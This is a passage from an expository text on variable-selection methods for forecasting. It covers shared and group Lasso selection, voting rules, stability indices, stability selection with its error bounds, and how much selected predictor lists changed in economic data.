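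With separate Lassos, many predictors were selected at some quantiles but not at neighboring ones. This can make the forecasts inconsistent, with the forecast 20th percentile falling below the 10th. In out-of-sample forecasts for 1965 to 2021, these crossings occurred in 32% of months with separate Lassos and 2% with shared selection. Shared selection does not rule out crossings, because the coefficients can still differ between quantiles.

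The next table shows how much each method reduced the quantile loss, in percent, compared with using the historical quantile as the forecast.

| Quantile | Shared selection | Separate Lassos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 4.2 |

Shared selection averages 2.8% and separate Lassos average 1.9%, but almost all of the difference comes from the two extreme quantiles. When Li and Sherwood averaged the nine quantile forecasts into a single forecast of the mean, both methods did very slightly worse than the historical mean return.

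The comparison also covered three calmer periods, chosen to leave out major recessions. Shared selection did better at the 90th percentile in all three. At the 10th percentile, it did better in two but worse in 1965–1972.

Nine quantiles of one return also provide much less evidence than nine separate outcomes would. A useless predictor that happens to be related to one quantile is likely to look related to the next, because mostly the same months fall below both. For quantiles τ < τ′, these chance relations have a correlation of

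$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau')}{\tau'(1-\tau)}}$$

This is between 0.67 and 0.82 for neighbouring quantiles in the study, and 0.11 for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The study chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation, and its main analysis does not examine how the selected predictors change at other values of λ. The main analysis also puts all nine quantiles in one group and tries no other grouping, so it does not show whether, for example, separate groups for the low and high quantiles would select different predictors.

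### Leading indicators for a whole system

A vector autoregression forecasts each series in a system from the past values of all of them. In *Learning Leading Indicators for Time Series Predictions*, Gregorova, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2015) looked for leading indicators, a few series that help to forecast all the others. Their economic dataset has 20 quarterly US series. With three lags of each series, every outcome has 60 candidate coefficients and the system has 1,200.

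Their method shares predictors without using the group-Lasso penalty. Each series gets one non-negative weight, which multiplies its coefficients in the forecasts of all the other series. The weights must add up to a fixed number, κ, which pushes many of them to zero. A weight of zero removes all lags of that series from the other 19 forecasts, a group of 57 coefficients. Each series keeps its own past as a predictor, whatever its weight. A ridge penalty of strength λ limits the size of the coefficients before the weights multiply them.

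The algorithm alternates between estimating the coefficients with the weights fixed and estimating the weights with the coefficients fixed. Unlike the group-Lasso objective, this objective can have several local minima, so which predictors are selected may depend on the starting point. Gregorova and colleagues used a single starting point and set λ and κ by five-fold cross-validation.

They also tried a version that learns clusters of outcomes from the data, with separate leading indicators for each cluster. The next table gives squared errors for forecasts one quarter ahead, relative to a forecast of no change. The test period was the last 50 quarters.

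| Quarters used for estimation | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past only | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Separate Lassos | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Shared across all series | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Shared within learned clusters | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Both shared versions were significantly more accurate than separate Lassos with 50 and 75 quarters of data, but not with 30 or 100. Neither was significantly better than forecasting each series from its own past.

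Much of the shared method's advantage over separate Lassos may come from always keeping each series' own past values as predictors. In one of the study's simulations, ten series depended only on their own past, so there were no leading indicators to find. With 30 observations, the shared method's error was 1.14 times that of the true model, compared with 1.47 times for separate Lassos. A fairer test of sharing would let the separate Lassos also keep each series' own past values without a penalty.

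Shared selection helped when the simulated system had common leading indicators. In those simulations, with 100 observations, the relative error was 1.15 for shared selection, 1.36 for separate Lassos and 3.96 for forecasts from each series' own past. When every series affected every other, shared selection and separate Lassos were about equally accurate.

Gregorová, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2017) developed the cluster version further in *Learning Predictive Leading Indicators for Forecasting Time Series Systems with Unknown Clusters*. They again used 20 US macroeconomic series, now with five lags of each and 50 to 130 quarters for estimation, and chose λ, κ and the number of clusters by three-fold cross-validation. The method found three leading indicators for the whole system and forecast better than separate Lassos, but forecasts from each series' own past were about as accurate.

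They repeated the estimation on 20 resamples, each made by dropping the latest quarter and shifting the estimation window back. Even the two 130-quarter windows furthest apart share 111 quarters, so agreement between resamples is weak evidence of which indicators would be selected in a fresh sample. Neither study reports how the selected indicators change as λ or κ varies.

### One Lasso per outcome, with a vote

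A simpler way to get a common list is to run one Lasso per outcome and keep every predictor that enough of the Lassos select, say a quarter of them. The forecaster then re-estimates the model for each outcome using that list.

*The Anatomy of Commodity Risk* (Aslanidis, Bariviera and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with selecting predictors separately for each outcome. The study relates the weekly returns of 52 commodities to 36 candidate indicators of uncertainty, sentiment and financial conditions. It explains returns in the same week rather than forecasting them, but the selection problem is similar. A method may leave out an indicator for one commodity because the commodity doesn't respond to it, or because the data are too noisy to reveal the response. The lists of selected indicators can therefore differ widely even if all the commodities respond to the same ones.

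The main method in the commodity study therefore selects indicators for the common movement in returns. It first removes the part of returns that commodity-specific and sector variables explain, then extracts the leading principal components of the rest. Boosting with Multiple Testing, the method that Kapetanios and colleagues tested on inflation, then selects indicators for each component. All 52 commodities share the combined list of indicators, but each has its own coefficients.

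These approaches treat weak shared effects and strong isolated ones very differently. The next table gives each approach's probability of selecting a predictor when there are 16 outcomes, under the assumptions of the earlier group-Lasso example, including independent errors across outcomes. Each method's threshold is set to select 1 in 100 useless predictors. For simplicity, a plain average of the outcomes replaces a principal component.

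| True effect | Any of 16 Lassos | At least 4 of 16 Lassos | Group Lasso | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every outcome | 12% | 33% | 46% | 92% |
| 0.2 on every outcome | 73% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4 on one outcome | 72% | 5% | 46% | 6% |
| 0.8 on one outcome | over 99% | 5% | over 99% | 28% |

Requiring four votes detects weak shared effects better than requiring one, because each Lasso can then use a lower threshold (0.19 instead of 0.34). But a predictor with an isolated effect gets only one vote from that effect, however strong it is, and must get the other three by chance, so its probability of selection stays at about 5%.

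The group Lasso selects a predictor equally often whether it has an effect of 0.1 on all 16 outcomes or an effect of 0.4 on one, because both give a row of coefficients of length 0.4. Averaging the outcomes works best for weak effects in the same direction, because most of the noise cancels. But if an indicator raises half the outcomes and lowers the other half by the same amount, its effects also cancel in the average, although a second principal component might reveal them.

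Under a one-quarter rule, the number of votes a predictor needs depends on the number of outcomes. With four outcomes it needs only one vote, so the rule keeps every isolated effect that a single Lasso finds. With 52 outcomes it needs 13.

The vote also works badly if the individual Lassos select too many useless predictors. In the earlier comparison of rules for λ, the minimum-error rule selected about 16% of useless predictors. If 16 independent Lassos each do the same, about a quarter of the useless predictors will get at least four votes. With 52 outcomes, about 6% will get the 13 votes they need. A forecaster who sets λ for accuracy therefore needs a stricter vote, or many more outcomes, to select few useless predictors.

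When errors are correlated across outcomes, a useless predictor that gets one vote by chance is more likely to get others. In the extreme case of 16 outcomes with identical errors, the four-vote rule in the table would admit about 6% of useless predictors instead of 1%, while the group Lasso would admit 16%. Commodity returns move together, so both methods would need stricter thresholds than the table assumes.

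### How the choice of groups matters

The 2015 study also forecast daily flow at 15 measuring sites, eight on the Connecticut River in the north-eastern United States and seven on the Yellowstone River in the west. Upstream flow can help forecast downstream flow on the same river, but there is little reason to expect flow on one river to help forecast flow on the other. The next table gives squared errors for all 15 sites, relative to a forecast of no change.

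| Days used for estimation | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Lassos | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shared across both rivers | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Shared within learned clusters | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

When Gregorova and colleagues analysed each river separately with 75 or 100 days of data, shared selection across all its sites was at least as accurate as separate Lassos. When they combined both rivers into one system, the same method was no more accurate than separate Lassos at 75 days and significantly less accurate at 100. Learning the clusters recovered much of the loss at 75 days. But this approach has to find the clusters from the same data, and with 30 or 50 days it was significantly less accurate than separate Lassos.

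This supports splitting the outcomes when a forecaster knows they fall into unrelated sets. The choice made little difference in the macroeconomic data, where the two shared versions differed by at most 0.01.

Grouping lags also requires deciding how much freedom each group should have. In *High-dimensional censored MIDAS logistic regression for corporate survival forecasting*, Miao, Beyhum and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a listed Chinese manufacturing firm will fall into financial distress within a given number of years of listing. For firms that have survived six years, 95 quarterly variables with 24 lags each would require 2,281 coefficients, including the intercept.

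They first restrict each variable's lag coefficients to a combination of a few fixed curves. With four curves, for example, each variable needs four coefficients instead of 24. These coefficients form a group, and a sparse-group Lasso can drop the whole variable or only some of its curves. Selecting a variable therefore means selecting some pattern in its history rather than particular quarters.

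Miao and colleagues report significantly better forecasts than standard logistic regression at several horizons. Their method also corrects for firms that had not failed when the data ended, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the grouping alone. They estimate a separate model for each horizon, so the selected variables can differ between horizons. Selecting the same variables at every horizon would require groups that also combine each variable's coefficients across horizons.

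### False inclusions when λ changes

The group Lasso can still select useless predictors when the groups are correct. In *Oracle inequalities for a Group Lasso procedure applied to generalized linear models*, Blazère, Loubes and Gamboa (2013) simulated a single outcome, a count such as the number of cases of a disease, with predictors in known groups. They estimated the models on 50 observations and chose λ by the squared forecast error on another 50. In every design, ten groups were useless and every predictor in the other groups had a real effect. The next table gives averages over 100 data sets for five of their eight designs.

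| Real predictors | Group size | Real selected, Lasso | Real selected, group Lasso | Useless selected, Lasso | Useless selected, group Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 60 | 5 | 87.6% | 100% | 47.4% | 34.2% |
| 20 of 120 | 10 | 99.4% | 100% | 10.6% | 36.1% |
| 40 of 240 | 20 | 66.3% | 98.5% | 2.4% | 74.0% |
| 40 of 140 | 10 | 78.8% | 100% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| 60 of 160 | 10 | 54.2% | 98.8% | 8.9% | 37.9% |

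The group Lasso selected nearly all the real predictors but also three to eight of the ten useless groups. It selected more useless predictors than the Lasso in seven of the eight designs. The Lasso's lists were short partly because there were only 50 observations, which also kept it from selecting all 60 real predictors in the last design.

The group Lasso forecast better than the Lasso in all eight designs, even though it selected more predictors. In the design with 240 candidate predictors, its forecast error was less than a third of the Lasso's, although it selected 187 predictors on average and its coefficients were less accurate overall.

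In further simulations, Blazère and colleagues tried 10,000 values of λ. At some values the group Lasso selected almost exactly the right groups, but a small change in λ could add many useless predictors, because all the predictors in a group enter together. For this reason they call it less stable than the Lasso. They also varied the number and size of the groups, but always supplied the correct groups to the method.

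When there are several outcomes, a false group is one useless predictor with a coefficient for each outcome. With 16 outcomes, a small fall in λ may therefore add only one predictor to the selected list but 16 noisy coefficients to the forecasts. The rate of false inclusions is easier to carry over if it counts groups. In the second row of the table, 3.6 of the ten useless groups were selected.

The group Lasso's success in finding real predictors carries over less well to forecasts of several outcomes. In the 2013 simulations, the members of each real group had equal effects and were correlated, so they could replace one another and the ordinary Lasso often missed some. With several outcomes, a group contains the same predictor's coefficients in different regressions, which cannot replace one another in this way. When effects are weak, shared selection also works best if they are equal.

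Li and Sherwood estimated five quantiles from simulated data with four real predictors, 20 to 100 candidates and 200 to 1,000 observations, setting λ by five-fold cross-validation. Shared selection generally selected more useless predictors than a separate Lasso for each quantile, but missed fewer real ones. It also estimated the quantiles more accurately in almost every design, though this advantage became negligible as the sample grew.

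## Measuring the stability of a selection and improving it

A list of selected predictors might change with a different λ, a different sample from the same period, or a different estimation date, and a list that is stable in one of these respects can be unstable in another. If two predictors are close substitutes, for example, the Lasso can keep the same one over a wide range of λ but select the other in a slightly different sample. A predictor that appears in every resample of the past twenty years of data can still drop out once the economy changes.

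### Overlap, frequency and agreement beyond chance

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two selected sets by dividing the number of predictors in both by the number in at least one. In the earlier five-predictor example, the Lasso selected {A, B} at λ = 0.2 and {A, B, C} at λ = 0.1, so the index is 2/3. The index can also compare the sets selected at two estimation dates. Windows with no observations in common give the best test, since neighbouring rolling windows share almost all their data.

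To see how the selected set changes with the sample, the forecaster draws many resamples and computes each predictor's selection frequency. Suppose there are ten candidates and five resamples. Three resamples give {A, B, C}, one gives {A, B, D} and one gives {A, D, E}. The selection frequencies are 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.4 for D, 0.2 for E and zero for the other five.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, combine the frequencies into a single index. They had found at least 15 measures of stability in use, and warn that with so many to choose from, researchers may drift towards the one that flatters their method. None of the 15 had all five properties they considered essential. For example, a measure should work when the sets differ in size, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have the same expected value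 for any purely random selection. Their own index has all five:

$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1p\sum_j\frac{M}{M-1}f_j(1-f_j)}{\frac qp\left(1-\frac qp\right)}$$

where M is the number of resamples, fⱼ the selection frequency of predictor j, q the average number selected and p the number of candidates. In the example, the sum in the numerator is 1, so the numerator is 0.1. The denominator is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the index is 0.52.

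When every set has the same size q, the index equals (overlap − q²/p)/(q − q²/p), where "overlap" is the average number of predictors that two sets share. Here two sets share 2 of their 3 predictors on average, and random sets would share 0.9, so the index is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. If the same five lists had been chosen from 100 candidates, random sets would share 0.09 on average, and the index would rise to 0.66.

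The correction matters most when a method selects a large share of the candidates. If a method picks nine of ten candidates at random, the Jaccard index between any two selections is at least 0.8, while the corrected index averages about zero.

Nogueira and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as excellent and values below 0.4 as poor, following a convention from research on agreement between raters. When every resample selects nothing, the selections agree perfectly, but the index is undefined because its formula becomes 0/0. This happened with the one-standard-error Lasso in most of the inflation forecasts described earlier.

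### Stability selection step by step

Selection frequencies can also decide which predictors to keep. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this stability selection:

1. Choose a range of λ values, or limit how many predictors the Lasso may select in each run.
2. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
3. Run the Lasso on that half over the whole range of λ and record which predictors it selects at each value.
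4. Repeat with new halves, typically 100 times.
5. Compute each predictor's selection frequency at each λ.
6. Keep every predictor whose highest frequency reaches a cut-off π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Selection frequencies tend to depend less on λ than a single selected set does. In *Semi-analytic approximate stability selection for correlated data in generalized linear models*, Takahashi and Kabashima (2020) use data from 62 tissue samples, with 2,000 genes as predictors of colon cancer. The genes that the Lasso selected changed greatly with λ, while the selection frequencies changed much less. However, Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that computing the frequencies from 100 half-samples takes about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation when predictors outnumber observations.

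They also proved a bound on V, the number of useless predictors that the method keeps:

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

Here q is the average number of predictors that the Lasso selects from a half-sample for at least one λ in the range. With 100 predictors, 10 selected on average and a cut-off of 0.9, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 100) = 1.25.

The proof splits the data randomly into two halves. Under the assumptions, a useless predictor has at most a q/p = 10% chance of being selected in one half, and so at most a 1% chance of being selected in both. To reach a selection frequency of 0.9 over many such splits, it must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. The probability of that is at most 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125, so with 100 predictors, the expected number of useless ones that reach this frequency is at most 1.25.

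The bound can be very loose. In the earlier setting of 400 observations, a noise variance of one and 100 uncorrelated predictors, five of them with a coefficient of 0.5, the Lasso at λ = 0.137 selects about ten predictors from each half-sample, five real and five useless. The half-sample coefficients vary around the full-sample coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a predictor needs a full-sample coefficient of about 0.137 + 1.28 × 0.05 = 0.20 to reach a selection frequency of 0.9. On average, only about 0.006 useless predictors would reach it, far below the bound of 1.25.

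In this case stability selection only applies a stricter threshold, so it misses weak predictors more often. A real predictor with a coefficient of 0.15 would pass about 15% of the time, whereas the ordinary Lasso at the same λ would select it 60% of the time. This is consistent with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations, in which stability selection was about as good as the Lasso at finding real predictors without errors when predictors were independent, and better when they were correlated.

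### What the bound assumes

The bound requires independent observations and a selection method that does no worse than random guessing. It also requires the useless predictors to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that the method treats them all alike. This condition fails if one useless predictor is closely related to the real ones. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, the Lasso selected the useless R at every low λ because R had a correlation of 0.6 with both P and Q. It would also select R in nearly every half-sample, so R would pass any cut-off.

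Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is the randomised Lasso, which multiplies each predictor's penalty by a random factor in every run. If each penalty doubles with probability one half in the noise-free example at λ = 0.1, R is left out in three draws out of eight. Its selection frequency falls to about 0.63 while P and Q remain at 1, so a cut-off of 0.9 now removes R. They proved that this method can find the right set even when the irrepresentable condition fails, provided that the correlations meet a weaker condition and the real predictors have large enough coefficients.

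The randomised Lasso also worked on their gene data, where they had left six genes intact and shuffled the other 4,082. Cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Ordinary stability selection ranked four of the intact genes above every shuffled gene, and the randomised Lasso did so for all six. However, Nouraie and colleagues report that drawing new random penalties for each subsample performed very poorly in their own simulations. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) handles correlated useless predictors differently, by adding random noise to the predictors themselves.

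In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) remove the exchangeability assumption. They draw the half-samples in complementary pairs, so that each pair uses every observation once. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, whereas the original strictly applies only to the average over all possible half-samples. The bound can be tightened by assuming that the share of pairs in which both halves select a given predictor has a single-peaked distribution, as it did in their simulations. The table applies both versions to the same example, with 50 pairs.

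| Cut-off | Bound without the single-peak assumption | Bound with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.43 |

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that these bounds limit the number of predictors kept despite a low probability (here at most 10%) of selection in a half-sample. R has a high probability of selection, so it does not count as an error even if it is useless.

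### Blocks for time series

When observations are persistent, random half-samples are misleading for the same reason as random folds in cross-validation: a chance relation between a useless predictor and the outcome will show up in both halves. If the predictor and the noise both carry over 0.9 of their value each period, and there are 100 periods, the predictor's covariances with the noise in two random halves have a correlation of about 0.8. With independent data this correlation is zero, and the step in the proof that squares the 10% relies on that.

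Forecasters can reduce the problem by drawing blocks of consecutive observations. With 200 quarters, they could form ten blocks of 20 quarters and run the Lasso on five blocks at a time. They need to construct the lags and future outcomes before cutting the data into blocks, so that each row pairs the right dates. If outcomes overlap, dropping a few periods at the edges of each block also helps.

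Longer blocks make the halves more nearly independent, but there are fewer blocks to choose from. Ten blocks allow only 252 different halves, all drawn from the same ten pieces of history. The bounds do not strictly apply to such data, so a calculated figure of 1.25 false selections is at best a rough guide.

### When near-duplicates split the vote

Stability selection can also omit a strong predictor that has a close substitute. Suppose two almost identical measures of factory activity are the best predictors of output. The Lasso selects exactly one of them in every half-sample, choosing each about half the time. Both therefore fail a cut-off of 0.6, while a much weaker predictor with no substitute passes with a frequency of 0.7. The final list then omits factory activity, and a forecast based on that list is worse.

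*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that stability selection depends on how well its frequencies rank the predictors, and near-duplicates distort that ranking. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often the Lasso selects at least one member of a set of related predictors. For factory activity, this frequency is 1. The forecaster should define the sets before seeing the results and group only predictors that can substitute for one another, because a set of useless predictors can also have a high frequency. If ten unrelated useless predictors are each selected in 10% of half-samples, and their selections are independent, at least one is selected in about 65% of half-samples.

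### Elastic net, adaptive Lasso and factor removal

The elastic net makes the Lasso less likely to choose between substitutes. In glmnet's scaling its penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j\Big(\alpha|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\beta_j^2\Big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

In the earlier example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and covariances of 0.50 and 0.48 with the outcome, the second predictor entered the Lasso only when λ fell to 0.30. In the elastic net with α = 0.5, it enters when αλ, the Lasso part of the penalty, falls to about 0.45. At αλ = 0.30, the elastic net coefficients are 0.11 and 0.06, compared with 0.20 and 0 for the Lasso. Swapping the two covariances would swap the elastic net coefficients but leave the selected set unchanged.

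However, the list of predictors becomes longer, and a useless near-duplicate of a real predictor enters it as easily as a useful one. The coefficients also shrink more, and the forecaster has to choose α as well as λ.

The adaptive Lasso instead divides each predictor's penalty by the size of its coefficient in a first estimation. If the first estimates for P, Q and R are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, R's penalty is nine times that of the others, and in the noise-free example R never enters the model. But if the first estimates come from a Lasso that happened to choose the wrong substitute, the second step will probably repeat the mistake.

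Forecasters can reduce the correlation between predictors before selection by removing common factors. They extract the first few principal components, regress every predictor on them, and run the Lasso on the residuals, keeping the components in the forecast. If one factor accounts for all of the 0.9 correlation among a group of series, their residuals are uncorrelated, and the Lasso no longer substitutes one series for another.

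But what is left of a series after removing the common factors may predict the outcome too weakly for the Lasso to select it. Suppose the outcome has a variance of one and depends on a single series in the group, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the factor captures 90% of that series' predictive power. The remainder, once standardised, has a covariance of only 0.16 with the outcome, less than two standard errors from zero with 100 observations. The Lasso may well select no series at all, even though the forecast is almost as good as before. If it does select one, it has selected only the movements specific to that series, not the series itself. The number of factors can also change the list of selected series. Removing common movements does not always shorten the list, and the prefiltered Lasso selected long lists in the earlier inflation forecasts.

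### Choosing λ by stability

A forecaster can also keep the same method and choose a λ at which its selections agree across subsamples. In *Consistent Selection of Tuning Parameters via Variable Selection Stability*, Sun, Wang and Fang (2012) split the data into two random halves, run the Lasso on each, and measure the agreement between the two selected sets with Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected index. They average the agreement over 20 splits and take the smallest λ whose average is at least 90% of the maximum. Taking the smallest helps to keep weak predictors, since a very high λ can produce excellent agreement on a list that omits them.

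In simulations with three real predictors among eight, the Lasso found exactly the right set this often:

| Observations | λ by agreement | λ by BIC | λ by cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63% | 26% | 9% |
| 60 | 81% | 32% | 14% |
| 80 | 89% | 38% | 8% |

The lead shrank when prediction became harder. With 100 observations, ten candidate predictors, five of them real, and much more noise, the figures were 35%, 31% and 11%.

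Sun and colleagues also predicted a blood marker in prostate cancer patients from eight clinical measures, estimating on 67 patients and testing on 30. Agreement and BIC led to the same four measures and a test error of 0.734. Cross-validation kept seven, with an error of 0.807. These results come from one random split, and Sun and colleagues measured test error after re-estimating the coefficients by least squares, which puts long lists at a greater disadvantage than the Lasso's own shrunken coefficients would.

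Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, use the Nogueira index in a similar way. They run the Lasso on many half-samples at each λ, compute the index, and choose the smallest λ at which it reaches 0.75. If the index never reaches 0.75, they choose the smallest λ whose index is within one standard deviation of the highest, using the standard deviation of the index across the λ grid.

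Nouraie and Muller simulated 50 observations on 500 predictors, only two of which affected the outcome, both with large coefficients, at three levels of correlation. The λ with the lowest cross-validated error gave poor stability, and the one-standard-error rule gave poor to intermediate stability. Raising λ until the stability index reached 0.75 increased the squared forecast error somewhat. At all three choices of λ, the Lasso selected both real predictors in at least 99.4% of half-samples, so the instability came from the useless ones. Nouraie and Muller consider the gain in stability far larger than the loss in accuracy, but the two have no common unit, and a forecaster may value them differently. The index levelled off after about 200 half-samples, twice the usual number.

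The method could not produce a stable list when the data did not support one. In data on 71 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes, the stability index never reached 0.75 and was slightly above 0.2 at the fallback λ. In data on 120 rats and 3,083 gene probes, it was about 0.15. A few genes in each data set still had selection frequencies around 0.6. A forecaster who reported only those frequencies would not show how much the rest of the list changed.

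### A Stable Lasso

*A Stable Lasso*, by Nouraie and colleagues, tries to determine in advance which of several correlated predictors the Lasso will favour. It first ranks all the predictors by a ridge-type method that accounts for their correlations, then multiplies each predictor's λ by 1 − 1/rank. The top-ranked predictor has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty and the tenth has 90% of it. Predictors far down the ranking have almost the same penalty as in the ordinary Lasso.

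The main simulations had 100 observations and 1,000 predictors in five groups of 200, each containing one real predictor. Correlations within the groups ranged from 0.8 to 0.99. Over 100 simulated data sets, the Stable Lasso had a median stability index of 0.75, while the ordinary Lasso had the lowest median of the methods in the first comparison. The Stable Lasso also selected predictors more accurately than the Lasso at every frequency cut-off, as measured by a score that combines missed and false predictors. An adaptive Lasso that started from Lasso estimates was even more stable but very inaccurate, because its selections contained the same errors across data sets.

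Nouraie and colleagues also compared it with a method that transforms the predictors to make them uncorrelated before selection. That method was slightly more stable but somewhat less accurate, and it selects transformed variables rather than the original predictors.

On data from 60 mice with 22,575 genes, the ordinary Lasso's index never exceeded 0.054, while the Stable Lasso's reached 0.85. The comparison is unfair because Nouraie and colleagues ranked the genes once, on the full data set, and used that ranking in every half-sample. As they note, almost any fixed set of unequal penalties makes the selections agree more, even one that favours useless predictors. The Stable Lasso selected one gene in every half-sample and another in 88%, but the top-ranked gene has no penalty, so it is always selected. Measuring the stability of the whole procedure would require ranking the genes again in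 each half-sample. The accuracy results in the simulations are better evidence for the method, because the real predictors were known.

### Prediction and selection scored separately

*High-dimensional regression in practice* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) compared seven methods in 2,394 simulated scenarios, with 64 data sets for each. The scenarios had 100 to 300 observations and 500 to 4,000 candidate predictors, of which 10 to 40 affected the outcome. Some used artificial predictors, either independent or correlated, and others used real gene measurements with simulated outcomes. All the relations were sparse and linear, which favours these methods.

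In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the choice of method mattered much more for selection than for prediction. In the median scenario, the gap between the best and worst methods was 14% for forecast error, 61% for the share of real predictors found and 68% for the share of selected predictors that were real. They left stability selection out of the prediction scores and ridge out of the selection scores. They also scored how well the methods ranked the predictors, and ridge often did best on this score when predictors were highly correlated.

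No method was best in every scenario. For prediction, the Lasso was competitive in most scenarios, and the elastic net rarely improved on it by much. In one of the hardest scenarios with correlated genes, the elastic net's error was 3% lower than the Lasso's, and ridge's was 7% lower. The adaptive Lasso predicted worst when the signal was weak.

Stability selection usually produced the lists with the highest proportion of real predictors, but it missed the most real predictors. With independent predictors, at most 55% of the predictors selected by the Lasso, the elastic net or the adaptive Lasso were real, while stability selection and SCAD exceeded 80% in some scenarios. The elastic net was most useful when several real predictors were highly correlated with one another. In one hard scenario of this kind, it found 15 percentage points more of the real predictors than the Lasso, and about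 the same proportion of its selected predictors were real (17%, against 18% for the Lasso).

With independent predictors, stability selection lost its advantage at the weakest signal, where the predictors explained 20% of the outcome's variance. Many economic outcomes are no easier to predict than that, so forecasters may not get the lists with fewer irrelevant predictors that it produced at stronger signals. Very strict settings can also be counterproductive. With 20 real predictors among 1,000, the strictest combination of cut-off, subsample size and error bound missed most of the real predictors and still selected some irrelevant ones.

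Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the lists of predictors were stable from sample to sample. But their results suggest that a forecaster who needs both a forecast and a list of predictors may do better using a different method for each.

### Reporting how far the list depends on λ

A forecaster can show how much a selected set depends on λ, and on the other choices behind it, in a few steps:

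1. State the rule for λ, the value it gave on standardised predictors, and the selected set. If the rule uses random folds, repeat it with other seeds and give the range of λ.
2. List the selected sets at half and twice that λ, together with the values of λ at which each predictor enters or leaves. Give the out-of-sample error for each of the three sets, so that readers can see whether the forecasts differ as much as the lists do.
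3. Run the Lasso on at least 100 half-samples, using blocks for time series, at all three values of λ. Report the selection frequencies, including those of predictors that narrowly missed the list, and the Nogueira index with the average number selected. Standardisation, factors, rankings and first-stage estimates all have to be computed again in each half-sample.
4. For groups of close substitutes defined in advance, add the frequency with which the Lasso selects at least one member.
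5. Repeat the selection at several past dates, with as little overlap between the estimation windows as the data allow. Show which predictors were on the list at each date, both with λ fixed and with λ chosen again by the rule, because a change in λ alone can change the list.

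## When selections held up in economic and financial data, and when they did not

In macroeconomic data, the Lasso has often forecast about as well as methods that use every predictor, but the predictors it selects have changed from one period to another. The evidence for selecting only a few predictors is better in some financial data. Researchers still disagree about whether economic relations are sparse, and the answer depends partly on what they assume about the size of the coefficients.

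### Good forecasts from changing lists

In *Forecasting using a large number of predictors* (2006; journal version 2008), De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin compared the Lasso with ridge regression and principal components on 131 monthly US series. They forecast industrial production and annual consumer price inflation twelve months ahead, estimating the models for each forecast on the latest ten years of data. They fixed the number of predictors the Lasso selected, so λ could vary from date to date.

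The table gives squared forecast errors relative to a random walk, a simple forecast that uses no predictors. A value below one means the Lasso did better.

| Predictors selected | Production, 1971–2002 | Production, 1971–84 | Production, 1985–2002 | Inflation, 1971–2002 | Inflation, 1971–84 | Inflation, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
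| 5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.65 |

Over the whole period, ten predictors worked best for both outcomes. The best principal-component forecasts had relative errors of 0.54 for production and 0.55 for inflation, and the best ridge forecasts had 0.56 and 0.62. The Lasso was therefore competitive, and with ten predictors its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with those from ten principal components. (De Mol and colleagues print the same correlations for both outcomes, so one set may be a misprint.)

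All of the Lasso's advantage over the random walk came before 1985. After that, the Lasso did no better than the random walk, however many predictors it used. Methods that kept every series also had little success, so selection was not the main problem. Principal components mostly failed to beat the random walk, and ridge with a heavy penalty beat it by only 2% to 5%.

De Mol and colleagues also published the predictors, about ten for each outcome, that the Lasso selected in January 1970 and in December 2001. The two lists for production had no predictor in common, and the two for inflation shared only building permits in the Midwest. Two random lists of ten from 131 candidates would share 0.76 predictors on average, so the lists agreed about as much as they would by chance. If each list had exactly ten predictors, the Nogueira index would be −0.08 for production and 0.03 for inflation.

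Some of the selected series were familiar, such as commodity prices and interest-rate spreads. Others, such as employment in mining, would rarely appear in a small macroeconomic model. The two estimation windows have no months in common, which makes this a demanding test of the list. But they are about thirty years apart, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the economy changed or the Lasso selected a different series with similar information.

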